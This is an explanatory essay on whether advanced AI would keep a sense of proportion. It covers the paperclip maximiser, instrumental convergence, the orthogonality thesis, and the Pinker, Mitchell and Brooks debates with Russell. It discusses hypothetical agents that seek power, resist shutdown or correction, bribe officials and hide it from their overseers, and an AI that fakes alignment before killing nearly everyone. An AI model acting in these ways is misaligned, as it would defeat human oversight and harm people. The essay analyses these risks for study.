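# Would advanced AI know when enough is enough? Intelligence, proportion and the orthogonality thesis

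## What would it mean for an AI to know when enough is enough?

A sense of proportion is the ability and disposition to judge when one has met a goal well enough, what means the goal warrants and whether it is worth pursuing. Many people expect that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would have this sense, and so would not wreck the world for something trivial. Since the early 2000s, some philosophers and AI researchers have argued that this expectation rests on a confusion between skill at reaching goals and the choice of goals. Their critics reply that anything worth calling general intelligence includes the capacity to question one's own aims. Much of the dispute depends on what people mean by "enough" and "intelligence". It matters for AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm.

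Suppose a stationery company puts an AI agent in charge of a warehouse and tells it to keep at least 1,000 boxes of paperclips there. In this literature, an agent is a system that has goals, forms beliefs about the world and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. This one can order stock, hire staff, install cameras and spend from a company account. A competent human manager given the same instruction would buy 1,000 boxes, or 1,050 to allow for damage, have them counted occasionally and get on with other work.

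The manager shows three kinds of restraint, and the phrase "enough is enough" covers all of them. One is stopping once the goal is met, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) illustrates it with a foraging animal that needs enough energy to survive the night and a flat-hunter who stops looking when a flat is good enough. A maximising chooser aims at the single best option and values its options the same way whether or not it has reached that one, whereas a satisficing chooser aims at a range of acceptable outcomes and behaves differently once it is inside the range. "At least 1,000 boxes" looks like a range of that kind.

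The manager also keeps her means in proportion to the job. She may count the stock every month, but she won't buy the paperclip factory to secure supply or bribe the fire inspector who wants some of the boxes moved, even if either would make the stock a little safer. Finally, she can ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. If the company stopped selling paperclips last spring, she will ring head office before she reorders.

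An agent could have some of these abilities without the others. It could stop at exactly 1,000 boxes but steal all of them, or it could be thrifty and scrupulous but spend forty years maintaining a stock that nobody will ever buy.

### Four steps in "common sense"

People who expect a clever machine to behave sensibly tend to put all of this down to common sense. To behave sensibly, though, the system has to understand what the company meant, judge what is proportionate, care about that judgement (give it weight when choosing) and act on it. Any of these four steps can fail even when the earlier ones succeed.

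If understanding fails, the agent may fill the warehouse with 1,000 boxes that contain one paperclip each. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, collects examples that look like failures of understanding. In one, a superintelligent machine is ordered to "make all people happy" and considers lobotomizing everyone, surgically fixing a smile on every face, or killing everyone so that no unhappy people remain. Yampolskiy's paradox is that people fear superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense". But the machine in his example picks whichever method is fastest or cheapest, and it could do that while knowing what the person meant. The example therefore fits a failure of caring at least as well as a failure of understanding.

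An agent can try to be proportionate and still fail through poor judgement alone. For example, it might understand that the company wants an ordinary stock kept in an ordinary way, but badly overestimate the risk of theft and hire armed guards. An anxious new employee might make the same kind of mistake.

Suppose now that the agent judges correctly. Asked for a memo, it explains accurately that armed guards are excessive and that the directors would be appalled. It hires the guards anyway, because it bases its choices only on the probability of having 1,000 boxes on the shelves. It knows what the directors would think, just as it knows haulage rates, but it doesn't care about their disapproval.

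Finally, the agent can fail to act on its judgement. It may give that judgement real weight and conclude that the guards are unnecessary, but an ordering routine it set up earlier keeps renewing their contract, or it forgets the conclusion halfway through a long job.

Talking to a system tests the early steps better than the late ones. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) reports asking GPT-4o, a language model already well behind the best, to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave avoiding harm as its reason. This is decent evidence that it understood the request and judged the means excessive, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do if it had a laboratory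 and a deadline.

### Goals, utility and two senses of "intelligence"

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve another goal. For the company, the boxes are instrumental, since it wants them so it can fill orders, which it does to make money. Much of the manager's restraint comes from knowing what the boxes are for, which lets her see that 5,000 would be pointless. In the worrying version of the case, the 1,000 boxes are the agent's final goal, so it has no further purpose to check them against.

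Decision theorists represent an agent's final goals with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number showing how much the agent prefers it. When an option's results are uncertain, the agent evaluates it by its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set standard. A maximiser can have a modest-sounding goal such as "at least 1,000 boxes", so we can't tell from the wording of the goal alone which sort of agent we have.

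The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon point out in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that expected-utility theory is normative. It describes how a rational person should choose, and people often choose otherwise. AI researchers nonetheless adopted it as the standard picture of a rational machine. In that picture, the designers supply the objective, which stays fixed however good the machine becomes at reaching it.

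"Intelligence" has a narrow and a wide sense. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses the narrow one, instrumental intelligence, meaning "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". It covers a narrow set of faculties but can apply to a vast range of tasks. The wide sense, general intelligence, covers all human cognitive abilities, which on some accounts include reflection on one's own goals. Müller and Cannon, who hold such an account, argue that a person whose upbringing had left them devoted to counting grains of sand could think about that goal and give it up, and they ask what would prevent a generally superintelligent machine from doing the same.

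A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. An earlier definition, in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), lists "general wisdom" among the fields in which a superintelligence would far outdo the best human brains. A reader could fairly ask how something so wise could fail to notice that it had enough paperclips. An agent that never questions its goal may be showing a lack of intelligence in the wide sense, but not in the narrow sense.

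### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known illustration of the problem, a machine that makes paperclips, appears twice in the same 2003 paper. Bostrom first uses it in a list of ways artificial minds might differ from ours, to show that they need not have humanlike motives. He writes that a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its top goal and feel no wish to rebel, or it could have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist every attempt to change it. He returns to the example in a passage on risk, in which a well-meaning team of programmers makes a serious mistake in designing the goal system. The resulting machine turns all of Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

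The paperclip maximiser could understand what people intend and judge what is right, but it has no reason to care. Bostrom says in the same paper that a superintelligence could do ethics better than people can, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence. He even suggests asking one to work out what we really intend by a request.

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom gives three examples of simple goals an AI could have: making paperclips, counting the grains of sand on Boracay, and calculating the digits of pi forever. He says it would be easier to build an AI with goals like these than one with human-like values. That claim is more plausible for an AI whose programmers write its goal by hand than for one that learns from a vast amount of human text. Thorstad likewise argues that nobody should assume a future superintelligence would need to receive its goals in such a primitive form.

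There is also some disagreement about what the example was meant to show. The AI Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on a discussion site for safety researchers, credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who raised it on a mailing list. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that people might give a machine a sensible goal, but its internal processes would settle on something else that looks arbitrary from outside, such as tiny molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips. Many readers instead took it as a warning that people might give a machine the wrong instruction. The warehouse company can reduce that second risk by writing "at least 1,000 boxes, at reasonable cost, and ask us if in doubt". But even a perfect instruction may not help if training has led the agent to value something else, such as the number on the stock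 counter.

The wiki entry also responds to the complaint that this sounds more like super-stupidity than superintelligence. It argues that turning the planet into paperclips would be stupid for a human, who would lose life, love and variety, but the maximiser values none of these and so loses nothing. This works as a reply about instrumental intelligence, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that a general intelligence would examine the goal itself.

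### Instrumental convergence

Writers on AI risk think an obsession with paperclips could be dangerous rather than merely silly because of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out an early version in 2008, and Bostrom lists five such means. An agent has reason to keep existing, since it can then do more for its goal, and to keep its present final goal, since a future self with a different goal would not pursue this one. It also has reason to seek greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The warehouse agent would therefore benefit from a larger budget and from not being switched off or reassigned to staplers.

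An agent with an unlimited goal can always use more resources, and humans are both a possible threat to its plans and a source of matter. A limited goal gives less protection than one might hope. Bostrom imagines a maximiser whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use spare resources to keep checking that there really are 32, and it has a reason to continue as long as nothing else it could do has higher expected utility. He adds that acquiring more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do so easily, or one surrounded by rivals of similar power.

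In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) makes the claim precise to test how far it holds. Tarsney models an agent as an expected-utility maximiser moving through a decision tree, a diagram of successive choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. To represent ignorance of the agent's final goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random, with no bias towards any outcome. Power is defined as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. If one branch of the tree offers everything another does and something more, the agent is more likely to take the branch that offers more. If a branch widens the agent's abilities in every direction, as extra money or energy roughly might, the agent takes it with probability 1. Survival usually turns out to be worth having on this analysis,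 because a destroyed agent can do nothing, while a surviving agent can choose to do nothing and normally has many other options.

But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and for these Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power will always predict which one a random agent is likelier to choose. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and can either eliminate one, leaving equal odds on the other nine, or raise one to a probability of 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is "easy to please" is happy with nine of the outcomes (utility 1) and averse only to the tenth (utility 0). It gets an expected utility of 1 from eliminating the bad outcome and 11/12 from raising the odds of a good one. An agent that is "hard to please" values only one outcome, and gets 1/9 from eliminating one of the others and 1/4 from raising the odds of the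 one it values. Without some information about the agents' goals, no ranking of the two options by power can predict both choices.

Almost any future with 1,000 boxes in it satisfies the warehouse agent's goal, so the agent has reason to seek power only to protect against the few futures in which the stock runs short. This gives it less reason to seek power than the paperclip maximiser has. But as in the example of the 32 paperclips, there is no obvious limit to how much protection it would seek when adding more has no downside.

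Tarsney finds that convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most maximisers would find that tempting, unless their prospects were already very good without it or they had to give up a great deal to attempt it. If future AI agents instead live among many others of comparable strength, where grabbing power is risky and closes off other things they value, the argument may be of relatively little use for predicting what they will do. Tarsney also uses the random goals only to model ignorance, does not argue that training would produce anything like them, and leaves open that real systems might have values that disincline them to seek power.

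Thorstad is more sceptical, and his objection comes close to the idea of proportion. The fact that power would help an agent does not show that the agent will pursue it, let alone that it will go as far as permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The catastrophic version of the argument therefore needs an extra premise, that the agent has no such competing values or holds them too weakly to stop it. This premise is true of the paperclip maximiser by definition, but it needs a separate argument for a system that people train on human writing and then put to work. Those who expect intelligence to bring a sense of proportion think that argument will fail.

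## Why do some people expect intelligence to bring a sense of proportion?

The optimists in this debate start from what a machine would need in order to be dangerous. To take over a factory, let alone a planet, it would have to deal with suppliers, officials and engineers, foresee their objections and keep many considerations in mind at once. A machine that could do all this would seem able to notice that it was overdoing things. This argument doesn't depend on clever people always being sensible. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks have each defended a version of it, but they hold different views of what intelligence is, so an objection that works against one of them may not apply to the others.

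### Pinker's argument that the scenarios refute themselves

Pinker's version is in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), which he adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He criticises stories in which a machine carries out an order too literally. One machine, told to maintain the water level behind a dam, floods a town. Another, told to maximise human happiness, puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Pinker says these stories assume designers who are gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but wreaks havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He thinks real intelligence would prevent these blunders because, in his view, it includes the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and to work out what a speaker means in context.

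The argument about the machine has three premises:

1. Only a very intelligent machine could do damage on this scale.
2. Being very intelligent includes being good at balancing goals and reading intentions.
3. A machine that was good at both would not flood a town to keep a reservoir level.

It would follow that no machine could be both able to cause the catastrophe and inclined to cause it.

The second premise is quite plausible, at least where the machine has to work among people. A machine that couldn't tell what people meant would probably fail early and visibly, before it did much damage. The warehouse agent, for example, must read contracts, answer emails and guess what terms a supplier will accept. If it filled the shelves with boxes of one paperclip each, the company would replace it long before trusting it with a bigger budget.

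The third premise is weaker because it assumes that a machine will do what it can do. An agent can only balance the goals it has. If the warehouse agent's only goal is to have boxes on shelves, it may weigh cameras against locks skilfully, but it won't take the staff's privacy into account. It can also work out exactly what the directors meant by their instruction and use that knowledge only to predict when they will try to dismiss it.

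This argument is also in tension with another part of the same essay. Pinker describes intelligence as a "contraption of gadgets", a collection of separate modules for separate problems, and calls the AI systems of the time idiot savants. If that is right, a machine might be excellent at chemistry and poor at reading intentions. Pinker could answer that such a lopsided machine would never get control of anything important, but that claim about how much power it could gain needs its own evidence.

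### Where Pinker thinks goals come from

Pinker also says in the same essay that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence". He had used nearly the same words three years earlier in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker 2015), a reply to people who expect clever machines to want to rule. He argued that humans want to dominate one another because natural selection gave them that drive, and that intelligence does not require it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of large neural networks), made the same point about self-preservation and jealousy, which he said machines would have only if people built them in.

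This seems at first to undercut the claim that intelligence would stop a machine from flooding the town. If intelligence does not supply goals, there is no obvious reason it would supply concern for the people downstream.

The two claims fit together if they mean that designers supply many goals at once and intelligence then balances them. Pinker gave the example of a car in a recorded conversation with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (Future of Life Institute, 2020). Carmakers design a car to get from A to B quickly, but they also fit brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. On this reading, the dam controller spares the town because its makers gave it the goal of not drowning people, and its intelligence lets it pursue that goal while controlling the water level.

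But then the sense of proportion comes partly from the makers, and a machine's intelligence alone doesn't guarantee it. Pinker said much the same in 2015. He expected engineers to build in safeguards with the same common sense that went into food processors and table saws, and he thought slow progress in AI would give them plenty of time. That is a reasonable argument about engineering, but it shows at most that a catastrophe would require people to make a bad mistake, not that the scenario contradicts itself.

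Pinker sometimes seems to make a stronger claim. He told Russell that a powerful optimiser with a single goal would be a menace, but also "self-evidently unintelligent". On this view, a machine can be unintelligent because of its goal, however well it pursues that goal, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that goals are extraneous to intelligence.

Pinker suggested one way that reasoning could lead to concern for others. An agent whose interests depend on how others treat it has to persuade them, and it can't do that by saying that only its own interests count. No logical difference between "me" and "you" supports that claim, so it has to grant others what it asks for itself. This is a serious argument for agents that live among equals. It weakens as an agent becomes powerful enough not to need anyone's agreement, which is the case people worry about. Even an agent that depended on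 others might offer fair terms only for as long as it had to.

### Russell's reply about many goals

In the Future of Life Institute transcript, Russell called the contrast between one goal and many "a complete red herring". An agent with several goals still has to choose when they conflict, so it needs a way to judge which overall result is better. Once it can compare all the possible results, it has a ranking of futures, and for the purposes of the argument that ranking is its goal.

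Suppose the company tells the warehouse agent to care about stock, cost and legal compliance. Dry air keeps paperclips from rusting, so the agent turns the humidity down as far as the equipment allows. The staff get sore throats, but the company didn't tell the agent to care about that. Russell argues that an optimiser will typically push whatever its designers left out to an extreme value if this yields even a small gain on what they included. His own example is the colour of the sky. Lists of human values leave it out because nobody is currently proposing to change it, but many people would be upset to find it orange with pink stripes.

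The reply challenges the idea that designers can make a powerful optimiser safe just by giving it more goals, but it doesn't show that every system with many goals will behave badly. Russell assumes the usual picture of a machine with a fixed objective, which he calls the standard model and wants researchers to abandon. Pinker responded that sensible engineers build tools for specific problems and wouldn't give a generic optimiser unrestricted means to act.

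They also disagreed about how foolish designers can be. Pinker said that engineers would "test the living daylights out of" any system before giving it control of anything. Russell replied that Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of sums and still missed a fault in its arithmetic circuitry. Russell also recalled LeCun telling him that there was no real risk, because only a very foolish person would give a powerful system the wrong objective and release it worldwide. Russell gave the example of click-through, which is how often users click on what a site shows them. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped optimising for it years ago because it was the wrong objective.

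Capable engineers evidently can deploy the wrong objective on a global scale, which counts against Pinker's picture of designers who would never be so careless. But they also noticed the mistake and replaced the objective, as Pinker expects, so the example doesn't undermine his hope that designers can correct errors as they go. That hope depends on the system not resisting correction. A recommendation algorithm doesn't plan to stay in use, but an agent might if it understood how being replaced would affect its goal.

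Pinker doubts that a machine would defend itself in this way. He pointed out that his iPhone doesn't resist being dropped in a toilet, and that a bee will die to protect its colony. But an iPhone doesn't plan, so it is weak evidence about a machine that does. The bee is a better example, because it shows that an organism can be built to give up its life when something else matters more. That is consistent with instrumental convergence, in which survival is valuable only where it helps the agent's final goal. A paperclip maximiser would presumably let itself be melted down if this produced more paperclips overall.

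### Mitchell's argument that intelligence comes as a whole

Unlike Pinker, who sees intelligence as a collection of gadgets, Melanie Mitchell sees its parts as inseparable. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), she responds to Russell's example of a superintelligent climate system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero. She objects that the imagined machine has the breadth and flexibility of a human mind and the speed and precision of a computer, but somehow no common sense.

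She argues that human intelligence is strongly integrated, with reasoning that is hard to separate from emotions, desires and a sense of self. Some apparent defects, including our "irrational" biases, may be part of what makes us generally intelligent, because our intelligence evolved largely for living in groups. She expects any generally intelligent machine to be integrated in the same way. Its objectives would develop with the rest of its mind as it took part in human society, rather than being "inserted", and its common sense, values and social judgement would temper how it pursued them. She believes general intelligence can't exist without these qualities.

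In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". Mitchell uses his question to show that minds may not combine easily with computers. Our neurons carry out elaborate calculations all the time, but we can't give them a grocery bill to add up directly, and a thinking program might be equally cut off from the arithmetic of its own hardware. This is a good warning against assuming that a machine mind would have every advantage at once. But it doesn't limit the machine much, because a program that can't reach its own circuits can still use a calculator, as we do, and can do so thousands of times a second.

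Mitchell's position improves on Pinker's by explaining where concern for others would come from. On her account, a machine learns what to want and how to think in the same process, so making it care requires no separate step. She acknowledges that she "can't prove it".

The human case alone doesn't establish the conclusion. It shows that these qualities came together once, in a social primate, and even in humans they are partly separate. A successful confidence trickster understands what other people value and where they would draw the line, and uses that understanding to rob them. He lacks concern for them, but that doesn't make him bad at planning. A defender of Mitchell could say that the trickster is a parasite on a society of people who do care, and that his own restraint in most of life is normal. That may well be true, but it makes integration a matter of degree. Researchers have to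 study machines that learn from human writing to find out how far it holds for them.

### The Munk debate

Mitchell and Russell debated the matter on the Munk Debates podcast. Russell argued for the motion, which described the quest for true AI as one of the great existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) of our time, and Mitchell argued against it.

Mitchell held that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean when we give it incomplete instructions. If a general-purpose AI burned up all the energy in the universe to do some simple task, she said, it would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be a mistake to credit it with superhuman intelligence. Russell answered that a powerful system could pursue beneficial or harmful goals, and that it is very hard to write down what we mean by "good" as a single objective.

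Russell and Mitchell used "intelligent" in different senses. Russell meant the ability to bring about a wide range of results in a wide range of circumstances, which is roughly the instrumental intelligence Bostrom had in mind. Mitchell also included understanding the point of a request and responding to it sensibly. Her sense is arguably closer to ordinary English. We might hesitate to call a man intelligent if he burned down his house to get rid of a wasp, even if his method was ingenious.

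It helps to ask, without using the word "superintelligent", whether people could build a system that was able to seize all that energy and would do so for the sake of a simple task. If Mitchell means only that such a system wouldn't deserve to be called superintelligent, she hasn't said whether it could exist. Her 2019 essay does address this, because it implies that a system couldn't acquire the ability without also acquiring the judgement. That is a claim about the world, and whether it is true doesn't depend on what we call the machine.

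### Brooks's argument that a saboteur must understand the sabotage

Brooks says that a program clever enough to find ways of subverting human society to achieve goals that humans had set it would have to understand how it was causing those humans problems. His argument doesn't depend on a general theory of intelligence.

Much of this is surely right. To subvert a society, a machine has to predict how people will respond, and they respond largely to what harms them. If the warehouse agent wants to bribe a fire inspector, it must know that he is short of money and afraid of losing his job. If it wants to hide the bribe from the directors, it must know that they would object, and roughly why. The better it is at manipulating people, the harder it is to believe that it doesn't know it is causing trouble. Brooks has a strong case against any story in which a machine outwits all of humanity by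 accident and never notices that anyone objects.

Replying to Brooks in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell grants that the machine may be well aware of the problems it causes people but denies that this would stop it. Brooks supposes that the machine's best plan for reaching the goals people set it involves causing them problems. Russell infers that the problems must affect things people value but left out of those goals. The machine can therefore know all about them without counting them as problems, because "they are none of its concern". He concludes that a machine could behave this way and, given how Brooks sets up the case, inevitably would.

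"Inevitable" is a little strong. The harm might affect something the designers did include but gave too little weight, so the machine would take some account of it, but not enough. The conclusion also depends on the machine optimising the goals exactly as set. A machine that treated human distress as a sign that it had misread its instructions might stop and ask. Brooks's point about understanding would then matter a great deal, since the machine would have to recognise the distress. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, makes an objection of this kind. But someone has to build or train the machine to treat distress that way. Brooks assumes that the machine knows what it is doing to people, but this doesn't determine how it will use that knowledge.

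### Would a better definition settle the matter?

All these arguments involve the puzzle of how a machine could be superintelligent yet lack common sense. Yampolskiy calls this the singularity paradox, after the point at which machines overtake human intelligence. Pinker saw the same puzzle as a refutation, but Yampolskiy saw it as a danger and used his title to ask what to do about it.

A superintelligence without common sense is a contradiction if "common sense" means understanding, because a machine can't be better than people at nearly everything and also unable to see what an ordinary instruction means. But the phrase can also mean caring about what the instruction means, and a machine could understand without caring, though most of us rarely meet that combination. Because the phrase covers both, it is easy to prove that a superintelligence must understand and then feel reassured that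 it will care.

One could respond by counting nothing as intelligent unless it has good judgement and acts on it. The paperclip maximiser would then not be intelligent, and "a superintelligence would never do that" would be true by definition. Russell told Pinker that on such a definition "there isn't an issue", and that the question would then be how to create any such thing. The definition may be sensible, but it doesn't change the machine or make it easier to stop, just as refusing to call someone who speeds a good driver doesn't slow him down.

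Russell also gave an example he credits to the computer scientist Danny Hillis, in which the fossil fuel industry is seen as a machine that maximises a badly chosen objective, something like quarterly profits, while ignoring much of what people care about. Russell says people pointed out the danger about a hundred years ago and the industry won anyway. Pinker preferred the simpler explanation that people like energy, fossil fuels are convenient, and nobody has had to pay for the damage they do outside the market.

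Pinker's explanation is probably better economics, but it doesn't help his side much. Decision-makers leave out costs that nobody has to pay, and Russell's complaint about objectives in general was that they leave things out. The industry also did its damage without anyone settling whether it was intelligent. But people run it and governments can tax it, so we can learn little from it about whether a single artificial mind would behave the same way.

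A demanding definition can still be useful as a standard. Pinker likes to quote Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don’t fall down" because they just call it building bridges. Pinker takes the remark to mean that AI which avoids idiotic behaviour is simply AI. But it also reminds us that bridges stay up because engineers know how to build them that way, and Russell thinks AI researchers don't yet know how to do the equivalent.

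People may also prefer to buy systems that are intelligent in this sense. A company looking for a warehouse manager wants one with judgement, and it will get rid of an agent that hires armed guards to watch paperclips. This gives developers a strong reason to build systems that act in proportion, and is perhaps the optimists' best practical argument. But customers can only reject the excesses they see, so the pressure is weakest where an agent works unobserved or has learned what its customers dislike seeing.

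### What has changed by 2026

Pinker's overall view has not changed. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who is worried about AI, challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined but stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". His first example was the paperclip maximiser that consumes our bodies. In late November he appeared on Michael Shermer's podcast, and Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, presented him as thinking the arguments for doom deserve much more scrutiny.

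Language models have improved a good deal. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) reviews Pinker's past expectations of them. In 2022, they failed at sums like adding one trophy to two already on a table, and Pinker guessed that larger models would still fail in this way. In 2023, he noted that they couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could add the trophies, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

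Others besides Pinker expected slower progress. In 2019 Mitchell thought generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries". In 2020 Russell told Pinker that deep learning would stall unless researchers brought back older ideas from AI. He said deep learning did not let a system read a book and use what it had learned to design a radio telescope.

Alexander points out that the models that translate best also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in those skills. If abilities rise together like this, Pinker's picture of separate gadgets looks less apt, but his claim about misunderstanding looks better, because a machine able to rewire brains could very likely tell what "make people happy" means. His 2015 reason for trusting engineers was that slow progress would leave them plenty of time to add safeguards,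 and recent progress has made that much harder to defend.

The scenarios have changed too. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with one from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped to write. An AI waits until people believe they have aligned it with human interests. It gives them cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, covers the prairies with factories and solar panels, and finally kills nearly everyone because they are in the way. Pinker finds this as hard to believe as the paperclip scenario, and it may be just as unlikely. But this AI understands people well enough to deceive them for years, so his 2018 point about reading intentions gives no reason to think it impossible. To rule it out, he would have to show that such a machine would not have such goals, and he has said since 2015 that intelligence does not determine a machine's goals.

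## What does the orthogonality thesis claim?

Pinker's remark that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" is close to the claim his opponents start from. Bostrom named that claim the orthogonality thesis in 2012 and gave it its standard wording: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph. If one axis showed intelligence and the other final goals, an agent's position on the first would not limit its position on the second. The thesis is that more or less any final goal could, in principle, go with more or less any level of intelligence.

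If that is right, an agent could be brilliant and want nothing except boxes of paperclips on shelves, but it doesn't follow that anyone will build one.

### The qualifications

"More or less" covers several exceptions. Bostrom accepts that a very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A thermostat, for example, couldn't store the goal of running the warehouse as its founder would have liked. A goal may also have to be connected to an agent's decision-making, which takes some computing power. And some goals undermine intelligence, since a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would soon become less intelligent.

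The larger qualification is "in principle", by which Bostrom means logical possibility, as he explains in a footnote. Even if people knew how to build the intelligent part of a superintelligence, they might find it hard to give it a goal of their choosing. He also denies that the thesis makes superintelligent machines unpredictable. Anyone who knew what a machine's designers wanted, and that they were competent, could predict a good deal about what it would do.

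Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent can't keep the same goal at every level of intelligence if the goal is defined by what the agent would be like if it were more intelligent. Nor could an agent function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to write down, or if it needed twenty years to check what the goal was. Armstrong defends a narrower thesis, that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided the goals are of manageable complexity and don't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He doesn't need to argue separately for lower levels of intelligence, because an agent can always be made less intelligent.

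These exclusions give little reassurance about the warehouse agent, because its goal, "at least 1,000 boxes", is short and has nothing to do with how clever the agent is.

### Hume on belief and desire

A critic might say that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe, for instance, that a stock of paperclips isn't worth a human life, and that such beliefs would change what it wanted. Bostrom's first answer draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. On this view, known as the Humean theory of motivation, action also requires a desire. If you believe that the airport train is about to leave, you have no motive to board it unless you want to go somewhere it stops.

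Neil Sinhababu's *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (2009), one of the defences Bostrom cites, divides the theory into two claims. The first is that every action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, but no other mental state. The second is that reasoning can change what people desire only if a desire is among its starting points. The second claim matters more for machines. An agent that wants boxes on shelves could reason its way to wanting a forklift, but could never get from facts alone to wanting its staff to be happy for their own sake.

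Many philosophers reject the theory. Michael Huemer, in *Moral Motivation*, objects that people sometimes want to do something, judge that it would be unwise or dishonourable, and hold back because of that judgement. A Humean can reply that such a person also has an aversion to dishonour, and that the aversion was stronger. This reply seems too easy, since one could invent a desire to explain any action. Sinhababu tries to avoid the problem by identifying other signs of desire that we can check for. Desires direct our attention, and they cause pleasure or displeasure as our chances of satisfying them change. Someone who is averse to missing a flight feels anxious in heavy traffic and relieved when it clears. If the person who holds back feels dread at the thought of the dishonourable act and relief at having avoided it, those feelings are at least some evidence of a desire.

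Sinhababu claims only that the theory is true of human beings, and thinks other kinds of agent might work differently. But the orthogonality thesis is about which agents can exist, so Bostrom's case doesn't require every possible mind to be Humean. If human minds are Humean, minds of roughly our intelligence can form beliefs without acquiring the matching desires, and the remaining doubt is about minds far more intelligent than ours. Even if human minds aren't Humean, someone might still be able to build a machine that is.

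Bostrom also describes three ways in which the thesis could hold even if the Humean theory is false. In one of them, beliefs might motivate an agent by themselves, but a strong enough standing desire would override them. The warehouse agent's belief that armed guards are excessive would then motivate it a little, but its desire for 1,000 boxes would motivate it more.

Alternatively, an agent might become arbitrarily intelligent without forming the beliefs that motivate. This is a little awkward for Bostrom, whose 2003 paper suggests that a superintelligence could do ethics better than people. Such a machine would seem especially likely to form any such beliefs. But his thesis requires only that another machine, equally good at planning, could exist without forming them.

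The last possibility is a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires, though it still searches very effectively for ways to reach some goal. Even the correct theory of how human beliefs affect human desires wouldn't apply to it.

### Why Bostrom avoids the word "rationality"

Bostrom's thesis is about intelligence, and he explains his choice of that word with an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit imagines a man who cares a great deal about the quality of his future experiences, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. But if he has to choose in advance between an agonising operation next Tuesday and a slight ache next Wednesday, he picks the operation.

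Parfit calls this preference irrational. *examples of irrational desires* (2007), a post on a philosophy blog, explains that the man draws an arbitrary line and fails to treat like cases alike. The philosopher Sharon Street is less sure. She considers a version of the man who is still indifferent to his pain when Tuesday comes. He might feel it with the detachment of a Buddhist monk on hot coals, in which case he hardly suffers and his preference seems quite sane.

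Richard Chappell replies in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that this changes the example, because the man is now responding to how the pain feels and not to the day of the week. Chappell's test has the man choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, which a machine will make him experience in full, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday. If he still picks Tuesday, he is as irrational as Parfit thought, but if he picks Wednesday, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays.

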